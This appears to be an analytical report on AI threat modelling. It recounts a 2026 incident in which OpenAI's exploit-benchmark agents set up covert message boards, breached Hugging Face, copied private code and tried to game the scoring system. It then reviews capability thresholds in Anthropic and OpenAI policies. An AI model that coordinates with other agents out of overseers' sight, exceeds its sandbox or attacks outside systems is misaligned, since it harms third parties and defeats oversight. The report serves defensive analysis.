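OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model OpenAI has tested. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work separately. Many had budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

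| Date (UTC) | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Separate runs, with no internet access and no intended way to contact one another |
| 8 July | Access to the internet and, by the evening, a shared message board on one of OpenAI's internal services |
| 9 July | More than 50 participants on the board within three hours of its first message, a way to share files, and control of a computer outside OpenAI |
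| 10 July | Working credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users |
| 11 July | Data from a Hugging Face server in the early morning, and the ability to run commands there by the afternoon |
| 12 July | Far fewer agents, because many runs ended at about 01:30, but administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Copies of four private code repositories, until Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out |

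About 1,200 agents used the main board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI found that the attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

The two reports disagree on some details. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials where Wijk and colleagues count two. OpenAI also dates the first message on a board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00 and mention an earlier, less popular one. Neither difference changes the order of events.

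The later stages were faster than the earlier ones. The agents took about 35 hours to get from the main board to the credentials, 19 hours from there to the first data from Hugging Face, and another 11.5 hours to run their first command. A progress curve fitted to these intervals, like the curves for insurgent attacks, wouldn't measure learning, because the steps differed in difficulty and many more agents were working on the last one than on the first.

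### Sorting the gains by route

The agents gained capability in four ways, which ended at different times:

| Gain | What it let an agent do | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Start from other agents' notes and findings | 20 July, when OpenAI disabled the storage behind the board |
| Shared tools | Run code that another agent had written and tested | 20 July, for tools stored on the board |
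| Acquired access | Use the internet, an outside computer and Hugging Face's servers | 13 July for Hugging Face, when the company shut the agents out |
| Pooled agents | Divide up the work and repeat one another's successes | Largely on 12 July, when many runs stopped |

*Shared memory* let one agent continue another's work. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The new agent became a leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it. The board also preserved information when a machine restarted and erased an agent's recent memory. One agent found messages it had written but had no record of writing.

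The stored findings were still there after the agents that wrote them had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services. A threat model that resets the actor's capability to its starting value when every copy stops won't account for this kind of recovery.

*Shared tools* helped only when other agents could use them. In one project, at least three agents apparently discovered a technique before the agent whose version spread. Wijk and colleagues think the later version may have spread because only that agent posted ready-made code with instructions. RAND's studies of terrorist groups describe the same problem.

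*Acquired access* is the easiest of the four gains to model, because ordinary attack graphs already allow an intruder's access to grow. In this incident, the agents first used the outside computer for online research and later launched part of the attack from it.

*Pooled agents* are harder to model. Separate runs began to act as a group, but the agents didn't make more copies of themselves. OpenAI launched all of them, including new batches on 10 and 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

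Pooling can make a pathway much more likely to succeed even if no agent's skill improves. Suppose a pathway has three steps and each agent has a 0.1% chance of passing each one. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them completes all three steps is about one in 830,000. If they share every success, so that all 1,200 can attempt each step in turn, the chance is 34%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Attempts by copies of one model aren't, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

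In the state-variable model, an analyst can represent pooling by giving all the agents one shared record of access and knowledge and counting attempts across the group. The growth term for skill can stay at zero, since raising it too would count the same gain twice.

Inference compute also mattered, but it belongs in the agents' starting profile because they had it from the beginning. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers can use, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. The larger budget made the first bootstrapping step more likely.

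### What the agents had learned before July

The models' weights did not change during the attack. But OpenAI says it trained its research model while agents were already using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. The first message on that board dates from 12 May. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, because agents that communicated this way could do better on their tasks.

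How the threat model classifies the tendency to look for other agents depends on when the pathway begins. If it begins on 7 July, the tendency is part of the starting profile. If it begins in May, the tendency is a gain through a successor model, because earlier agents left messages behind and training then strengthened a later model's habit of using them. The agents didn't have to plan this or care about the later model's goals, so the possibility, raised earlier, that a system might refuse to build a successor with different goals offers no protection against this kind of growth.

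It also limits how much a defender can achieve by deleting stored information. OpenAI replaced the affected service on 6 July, which erased the old messages. The first transcripts in Wijk and colleagues' data begin at about 21:00 on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had a new board 19 hours later. They had lost the earlier agents' notes but could still work out how to replace the board.

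How much the training contributed is unknown. OpenAI says only that the training "likely" made the idea of a message board more evident. Agents started at least two boards on 8 July, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the other. They may have learned the habit in training, or capable agents given an impossible task may tend to think of asking for help. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to run the same test on a version of the model trained without the earlier board, and it hasn't reported doing so.

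According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised board, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. An analyst who had included that finding in the July starting profile would have expected agents to contact each other.

### Could a lone agent have done as much?

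Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that risked ending the run of the agent running them. A lone agent whose run ended could not use the result, but other agents could read it on the board and continue. Some agents with little budget left volunteered, while others did so under pressure from the group.

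There are good reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never reached their goal of passing ExploitGym's impossible tasks without being disqualified. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues say they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They would also need more experiments to know how hard some of the milestones were.

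The group's shared memory also spread a mistake. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answers, but they assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them, and hundreds of agents spent days on that problem. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Like the agents that relied on out-of-date experience, they were too confident in stored information.

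Coordination caused other problems. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another wrongly predicted a wave of machine restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

The investigation may also make the group look more impressive than it was. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

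How much the agents' capability grew therefore depends on which harm the threat model specifies. If the harm is unauthorised access to another company, the agents went from no access to administrator-level control of some of its systems, even though this may have brought them almost no closer to their own goal. A threat model has to measure growth at the steps that lead to its specified harm, whatever the actor is trying to achieve.

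A controlled comparison would give better evidence. Researchers could give one set of agents a shared board and isolate another, with the same tasks and total budget. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use after the incident.

### What a fixed single-agent profile would have predicted

Neither report includes a forecast made before the incident, so the comparison relies on a hypothetical one. Suppose that on 7 July an analyst had written a fixed profile of one agent with good hacking skills, several days of computing time, no internet access and no contact with other agents. The analyst would probably have marked the pathway to Hugging Face as closed, or multiplied several very small probabilities to get an even smaller one.

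| | Prediction from the fixed profile | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Who completes the pathway | One agent carries out every step | One agent suggested looking for credentials, another found them, and a third ran the first command |
| Effect of more runs | Each run adds one more independent attempt | One agent's finding helped hundreds of others |
| Timing | Agents attack at unrelated times | Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of agents on the board within hours of one success |
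| When a run ends | Its progress is lost | Other agents continue from its notes |

OpenAI similarly says organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction or "proceed linearly". The agents worked on many projects at once, and a gain in one could open a step in another. An analyst who draws the pathway as a single line would miss these connections. An attack graph would include them, provided all the agents shared the record of what they had gained.

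If the analyst had used a richer fixed profile, with a thousand cooperating agents that had internet access from the start, the attack would have looked plausible. But that profile would have hidden the best time to intervene, which was the evening of 8 July, when the agents had a message board but no credentials for Hugging Face.

The incident also shows why the model has to allow for losses. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. Defenders probably weren't responsible, since OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent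 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The remaining agents could still use the access the group had gained, and the downloads of private code came almost a day after the mass exit. A threat model that used one number for the group's capability and lowered it when agents stopped would understate what the remaining agents could do. The model needs separate variables for access, stored findings and the number of running agents.

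### Agents without production safeguards

The agents in the incident ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the usual instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. The company also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

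An analyst therefore can't use the share of agents that joined the attack as an estimate for a product with safeguards. Even if safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to contact others, the analyst can't simply divide the risk by 100, because the safeguards act on each agent and the growth came from the group. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of trying to contact others. At least two, the minimum for a shared board, will almost certainly try. If safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.05%, there is still a 9% chance that at least two will try, so the risk at this step falls by a factor of only about 11. Safeguards may also reduce the risk at later steps, which the analyst would have to estimate separately.

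For a developer's own tests, the starting profile should describe the agents as they run in those tests. In this incident, they ran without production safeguards, had larger budgets than customers get, and shared an internal service with thousands of other agents.

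## Where to set thresholds when early steps raise capability

A test of a single isolated agent on 7 July would probably have shown that it couldn't break into Hugging Face. Testing whether the agents could find one another would have been more useful, because most of their later gains depended on that. Developers usually set capability thresholds on the ability to cause a particular harm, such as making a biological weapon. If an attacker's capability can grow, developers also need a threshold on the step that starts the growth, because once an actor can take that step, its score before release no longer shows the most it could do later.

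Anthropic and OpenAI both have such thresholds for AI research. Neither has one for autonomous replication, although Anthropic did until 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, but it based that conclusion partly on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

### Why the early step needs its own threshold

Suppose testers measure an actor's capability as c₀ before release. If the actor can't complete any bootstrapping step, c₀ is the highest capability it will have on the pathway. If it can complete one, its capability may rise to c₀ + G, where G is the sum of the growth terms it collects, which the test doesn't measure.

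Sometimes an analyst can put an upper limit on G, for instance when the actor could afford only one tenfold increase in inference compute. The developer can then lower the threshold on the final harm by that limit. But nobody can reliably put an upper limit on G for a successor model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to act before the actor can build one.

The four-step pathway from earlier shows how much growth can affect the threshold. Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place before an actor's chance of completing the pathway reaches 1%. If the actor's capability is fixed, the chance reaches 1% at a starting capability of 0.93. If each success adds 1 to its capability, the chance reaches 1% at −0.77. A developer who ignored growth and set the threshold at 0.93 would therefore set it 1.7 units too high, and an actor starting at that threshold would already have a 26% chance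 of completing the pathway.

The early step is also easier to measure. An actor that starts at −0.77 passes step one in 32% of attempts, but would pass step four in only 2% if testers gave it that step alone. In 100 attempts at step four, testers would expect about two successes, which they could easily mistake for no ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both make a version of this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for research automation, partly because faster AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model able to bypass its sandbox or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

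### Choosing the step

A threshold should be set at an early step, because early capability gains raise the risk most. Most pathways should also require that step, or the actor will use one that avoids it. Blocking the optional detour in the earlier example would cut the actor's chance of success only from 13% to 4.7%, because the actor can still succeed without it. To cover every pathway, an analyst can list them all and find the smallest set of steps such that each pathway uses at least one. If that set contains two steps, the developer needs two thresholds.

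Testers must be able to measure the ability that a threshold is based on without causing the event they fear. They can safely test whether a model can install a copy of itself on a machine they own, but not whether it would spread across the internet.

Safeguards must still work after the test gives a positive result. A developer can restrict a model that *could* copy itself, but has little control over a copy already running on someone else's computer. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to apply the threshold first, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

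These criteria favour some steps over others:

| Step | When it comes | Pathways that need it | Can testers measure it safely? | Can the developer still act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting other agents without permission | Very early | Those in which separate runs cooperate | Yes, in a sealed environment | Yes, while it controls the machines |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Early | Many of those outside a developer | Partly, with simulated services | Mostly through banks and cloud providers |
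| Running a copy on outside machines | Often midway | Those that involve escape | In separate parts | Hardly, once the copy is running |
| Speeding up AI research inside a developer | Early | Few directly, but it raises the starting profile for later ones | Yes, in ordinary work | Yes, by keeping the model out of research |
| Building a stronger model alone | Late | Few | With difficulty | Probably not |

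Research inside a developer is probably the best place for a threshold, because the developer owns the machines and can watch the work. Contact between agents is a good second choice for a developer that runs thousands of agents at once.

OpenAI uses different criteria to decide which capabilities to track closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria suit final harms better than bootstrapping steps, since an agent that rents a server has not yet harmed anyone. OpenAI still tracks self-improvement, reasoning that a rapid acceleration could be hard to follow and have severe, irreversible consequences.

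### How replication lost its threshold

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). The first version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" that triggered only further testing and faster preparation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered didn't require the next set of safeguards, ASL-3. Those safeguards include protection against the theft of model weights by non-state groups.

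A model reached the checkpoint if it could carry out "a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks" that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this ability as a possible precursor to automated AI research and to systems that earn money and use it to run copies of themselves. Version 3.0, from February 2026, lists four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage, and automated research. Neither replication nor the checkpoint is among them. The sabotage threshold does cover one bootstrapping route, because it includes AI systems that could manipulate how a company trains their successors.

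OpenAI treats replication as a research category, which means it studies the risk but has set no High or Critical level for it. The company previously grouped replication, self-improvement and long-running independent work under "Model Autonomy". When it separated them in April 2025, it made only self-improvement a tracked category, because its threat models for the other two weren't yet mature enough. If the risk from replication grows, OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category too.

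OpenAI's definition also leaves a gap for agents that spread by hacking. It covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", and hacking is one of those capabilities. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers, as the agents in Palisade's tests did, would therefore fall under the cybersecurity thresholds instead. Those thresholds measure how well a model attacks defended systems, and an agent could stay below them while copying itself to poorly defended machines.

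OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes resource acquisition as an example in its highest tier for loss of control. That tier is for models that outperform the most expert people on most complex projects and can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is a late threshold for a step that can raise an actor's capability early in a pathway. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

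There is a reasonable case against an automatic replication threshold. Current agents probably can't earn enough to sustain a growing population, and extra copies don't give an actor any skill the original lacks. But agents have made working copies of themselves in tests, so having no checkpoint is harder to justify. A good checkpoint would trigger inexpensive measures, such as a test of the whole loop from earning money to starting a copy. Anthropic's old checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would no longer be useful, since recent models can complete longer ones.

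### The thresholds for AI research

| Level | What has to happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | A year's growth in effective training compute is "equivalent to two years of the average rate of progress" in 2018–2024 | At least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights |
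| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Company plans for security, logging and testing, with outside review of heavily redacted risk reports |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | The effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
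| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The 2025 version of Anthropic's acceleration threshold applied to the world's most capable model, whichever company had built it. "Effective" compute counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated that it had grown each year by a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from more efficient algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. Multiplied together, these give about 35 a year, or roughly 1,000 over two years by Anthropic's rounding. The factor of 3 was an informal guess. If it were 2, two years of progress would be a factor of about 550, so a developer could cross the threshold with roughly half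 the growth.

Version 3.0 dropped the calculation but kept the idea of two years of progress in one year. Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic chose the second meaning in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026 (Anthropic 2026, version history). Anthropic says this didn't significantly change the policy, but the threshold would be reached at very different times under the two meanings. In the returns equation used earlier, with λ at 0.7, researchers would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to double the rate of improvement, or four times as productive if progress depended equally on labour and a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

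According to the same history, the two later updates concerned outside review, biological weapons and reporting on individual models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two tests for automated research in the policy in force in November 2026. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company meets the second if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of research, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the 2025 wording, by contrast, a very large purchase of chips could have been enough.

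### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which read the full version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

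Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to tell investors about the risk. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that model hadn't met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a company's research can be speeding up enough to meet the threshold even if no single released model meets it.

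Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, based on her reading of METR's later report and Anthropic's policy.

Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.0, the company plans to keep complete records of critical development work, use AI to search them for threats, and examine its models more systematically for dangerous goals. It also plans to find weaknesses in its own safeguards more effectively than outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a version of this last goal, for its biological weapons filters, on 6 October. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful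 ones would set the pace.

Three weeks after its announcement, Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Chief executive Dario Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include such speed limits. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50–75%. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

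Unlike a threshold, a waiting period applies without anyone first having to decide whether a model is dangerous. It also gives testers time to examine the successor before the handover. But it covers only research inside the company, so it wouldn't slow an actor with a stolen copy.

The policies may change again soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

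### Ability, acceleration or harm

The thresholds measure three different things, and each kind can fail in its own way:

| What it measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at a bootstrapping step | Anthropic's old checkpoint and AI R&D-4; OpenAI's High level and its "superhuman" scientist | It may respond to ordinary, useful skill, or demand far too much |
| Acceleration | Anthropic's doubling; OpenAI's fivefold speed-up | It may trigger too late, and the cause is hard to establish |
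| Ability to cause the final harm | Both companies' biological weapons thresholds; OpenAI's cybersecurity levels | It doesn't allow for growth after the test |

*Acceleration measures* depend on lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already finished.

A post from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this argument against the Critical level. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would produce 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate before the halt applied. The post puts the total at roughly three years, and its author expects the speed-up to exceed fivefold. OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare releases. The post cites an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a range so wide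 that it would be hard to confirm a fivefold change.

Under Anthropic's twofold threshold, a developer that waited for a full year of doubled progress would also let two years' worth accumulate. Anthropic avoids this delay because it can act on what it expects. OpenAI's threshold has a more serious problem, because a slower acceleration would never trigger it. A company could move at four times the 2024 pace for two years, make eight years' worth of progress, and still be below the threshold.

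Thresholds based on expectation have their own weakness, because they depend on forecasts. METR couldn't publicly describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. Even estimates of past progress are very uncertain. The Indian Express reported that METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9. Read as a rough probability distribution, that estimate leaves about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2.

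A developer therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be before acting. Let E be the harm from acting when the threshold hasn't been crossed, and L the harm from failing to act when it has. Acting is better once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds E / (E + L). If acting too late is nine times as harmful as acting too early, the developer should act once that probability exceeds 10%. With uncertainty like METR's, that would mean acting when the estimate reached about 1.6.

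*Ability measures* can give earlier warning, but most developers want their models to be good at research. Almost any AI company would like to have a model at OpenAI's High level. If reaching that level required a halt, OpenAI would have a strong reason to argue that its model fell short. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only better security once a model reaches High, which makes the threshold easier to accept. It makes sense to attach less burdensome measures to early abilities and keep the most burdensome ones for stronger evidence. Even monitoring takes resources, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system has a computing overhead of about 20%.

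An ability measure can also be too demanding. The May 2026 post argues that OpenAI's superhuman scientist comes too late to be a warning sign, because by then the model would already do research better than the best people. In a related criticism, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

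Even with clear definitions, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its preset levels turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had appeared before the results came in. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed AI R&D-4, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

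The May 2026 post proposes a fixed threshold instead. Development would stop when METR's 50% time horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The post admits the number is somewhat arbitrary. A fixed threshold would be harder to reinterpret later, but METR would first need tasks long enough to measure a two-month horizon. Success on long software tasks may also be a poor guide to the judgement that research requires.

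On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different approach, a series of thresholds based mainly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

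For an actor that grows, that second limitation is serious. A model's perplexity stays the same when the actor buys more inference compute, writes a better scaffold or starts more copies, so perplexity alone could reveal only the successor route. The monitoring requirement could help with the other three routes if it covered the whole system of agents, but a test of whether people can follow one model's reasoning would miss what hundreds of agents post on a shared message board.

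### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Executives make the final decision at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each risk report, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. Both companies have commercial reasons to find that a model is still below the threshold. According to the May 2026 post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The post also criticises a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI's conditions for doing this include making a public announcement and keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

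Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that meets the research threshold and omits information readers need to assess the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see an almost complete version of the report. However, Anthropic's leaders decide whether the omissions are large enough to require a review.

METR's work in 2026 shows how useful such access can be, since it led to a public disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It also shows the limits of that access, because readers can't check the redacted evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

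McCandlish's concern is reasonable, because publishing the causes of an acceleration could spread it. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from whoever makes the decision. An outside body could see the evidence in confidence and publish only whether the developer had crossed the threshold. Neither company's policy gives an outsider that power.

### Why thresholds on final harms are still needed

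A threshold on a bootstrapping step can't replace one on the harm itself. An actor may already be able to cause the harm with its starting profile, or a human backer may supply whatever it lacks. In either case, a test of whether the model can bootstrap would miss the danger.

Thresholds on harms also help a developer choose safeguards. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer can block questions about biological weapons. But a finding that AI research has doubled in speed doesn't indicate which dangerous skill will appear next.

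The two kinds of threshold can overlap. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level in any category, in this case cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An actor could use that ability to cause severe damage directly, or to take over computers, steal passwords and escape monitoring. Safeguards against hacking therefore also protect against several bootstrapping steps.

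## Keeping an assessment valid after it is made

Developers compare each threshold with a test score, but that score soon goes out of date. Others may later write better software for the model, and an actor may gain money, memory or access during an attack. OpenAI therefore regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's full ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A developer can allow for later growth in an actor's capability by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold. It can also choose triggers in advance, such as a date or a change in the actor's resources, and test again when one occurs. The margin then has to cover only the growth that could happen before the developer finishes the next test and acts on the result.

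### Computing a safety margin

In this invented example, a model completes an average of 8 steps of a 32-step simulated attack with 10 million tokens, and each tenfold increase in the budget adds 5 steps. The developer requires stronger safeguards at an average of 20 steps. The projected score is

8 + 5 × (number of tenfold increases).

If the actor could obtain a hundred times as much compute on the way to the harm, its score would rise to 18, still under the limit. If it could also gain tools and memory worth another tenfold increase, its score would rise to 23, over the limit. The margin for all three tenfold increases is 15 steps, so the developer should have safeguards in place for any model that scores 5 or more. This model already needs them, although its measured score is less than half the limit.

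The verdict depends on the slope, which testers can only estimate:

| Steps gained per tenfold increase | Score after a hundredfold gain in compute | Score with tools and memory as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 7 | 22 | 29 |

Suppose the estimate of 5 has a standard error of 1. Compute alone then has a 16% chance of bringing the actor to the limit, even though the best estimate is 18. With tools and memory, the chance is 84%. A developer that acts once the chance exceeds 10%, as in the earlier example, should require safeguards in both cases. To keep the risk from compute alone at 10%, the developer would need a margin of about 12.6 steps instead of 10.

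An average can also hide dangerous runs. In the tests described earlier, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps but completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. If the harm requires every step, a limit on the share of runs that finish would be safer than a limit on the average.

### Gains that overlap

The value of tools and other software is harder to estimate than the value of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many techniques by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute on several benchmarks. Most of the techniques surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and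 some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one of these estimates. They took the figures from other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own methods. Many of the techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, are now standard, so a model that already uses them won't gain the same amount again.

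Also, the scale measures training compute, while the margin example uses tokens. On the science questions mentioned earlier, ten times the training compute was equivalent to about 14 times the tokens. At that rate, a tool equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute would add nearly 6 steps in the example.

Adding up separate gains can overstate the total. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a retrained copy picked the best. This improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times would, but it used about 200 times the inference compute. An analyst who has already assumed that the actor's token budget is 100 times larger, and then adds this technique as a tool, would count much of the same gain twice.

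Techniques used together may yield less than the sum of their separate gains, even when they don't use the same resource. Developers of the coding model AlphaCode made six changes to it, one after another. Together these raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them slightly lowered it when they were added. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques are used for the same task, though they had too little data to measure this.

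In the margin example, the actor reaches the limit if tools and memory add a factor of 2.5 beyond what compute already provides. If most of their tenfold gain overlapped with the gain from compute, leaving only a factor of 2, the score would be 19.5 and the model would stay under the limit. The tester can give the agent the larger budget and the tools together and measure the combined score instead of guessing the overlap.

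### Retests by date and by compute

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin, or "buffer", and cited Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met once the model passed half the tasks. In the logistic model used earlier, requiring 10% success instead of 50% provides a margin of 2.2 units of capability. That would cover about a 30-fold increase in compute if capability rose with compute at the rate in AISI's hypothetical case.

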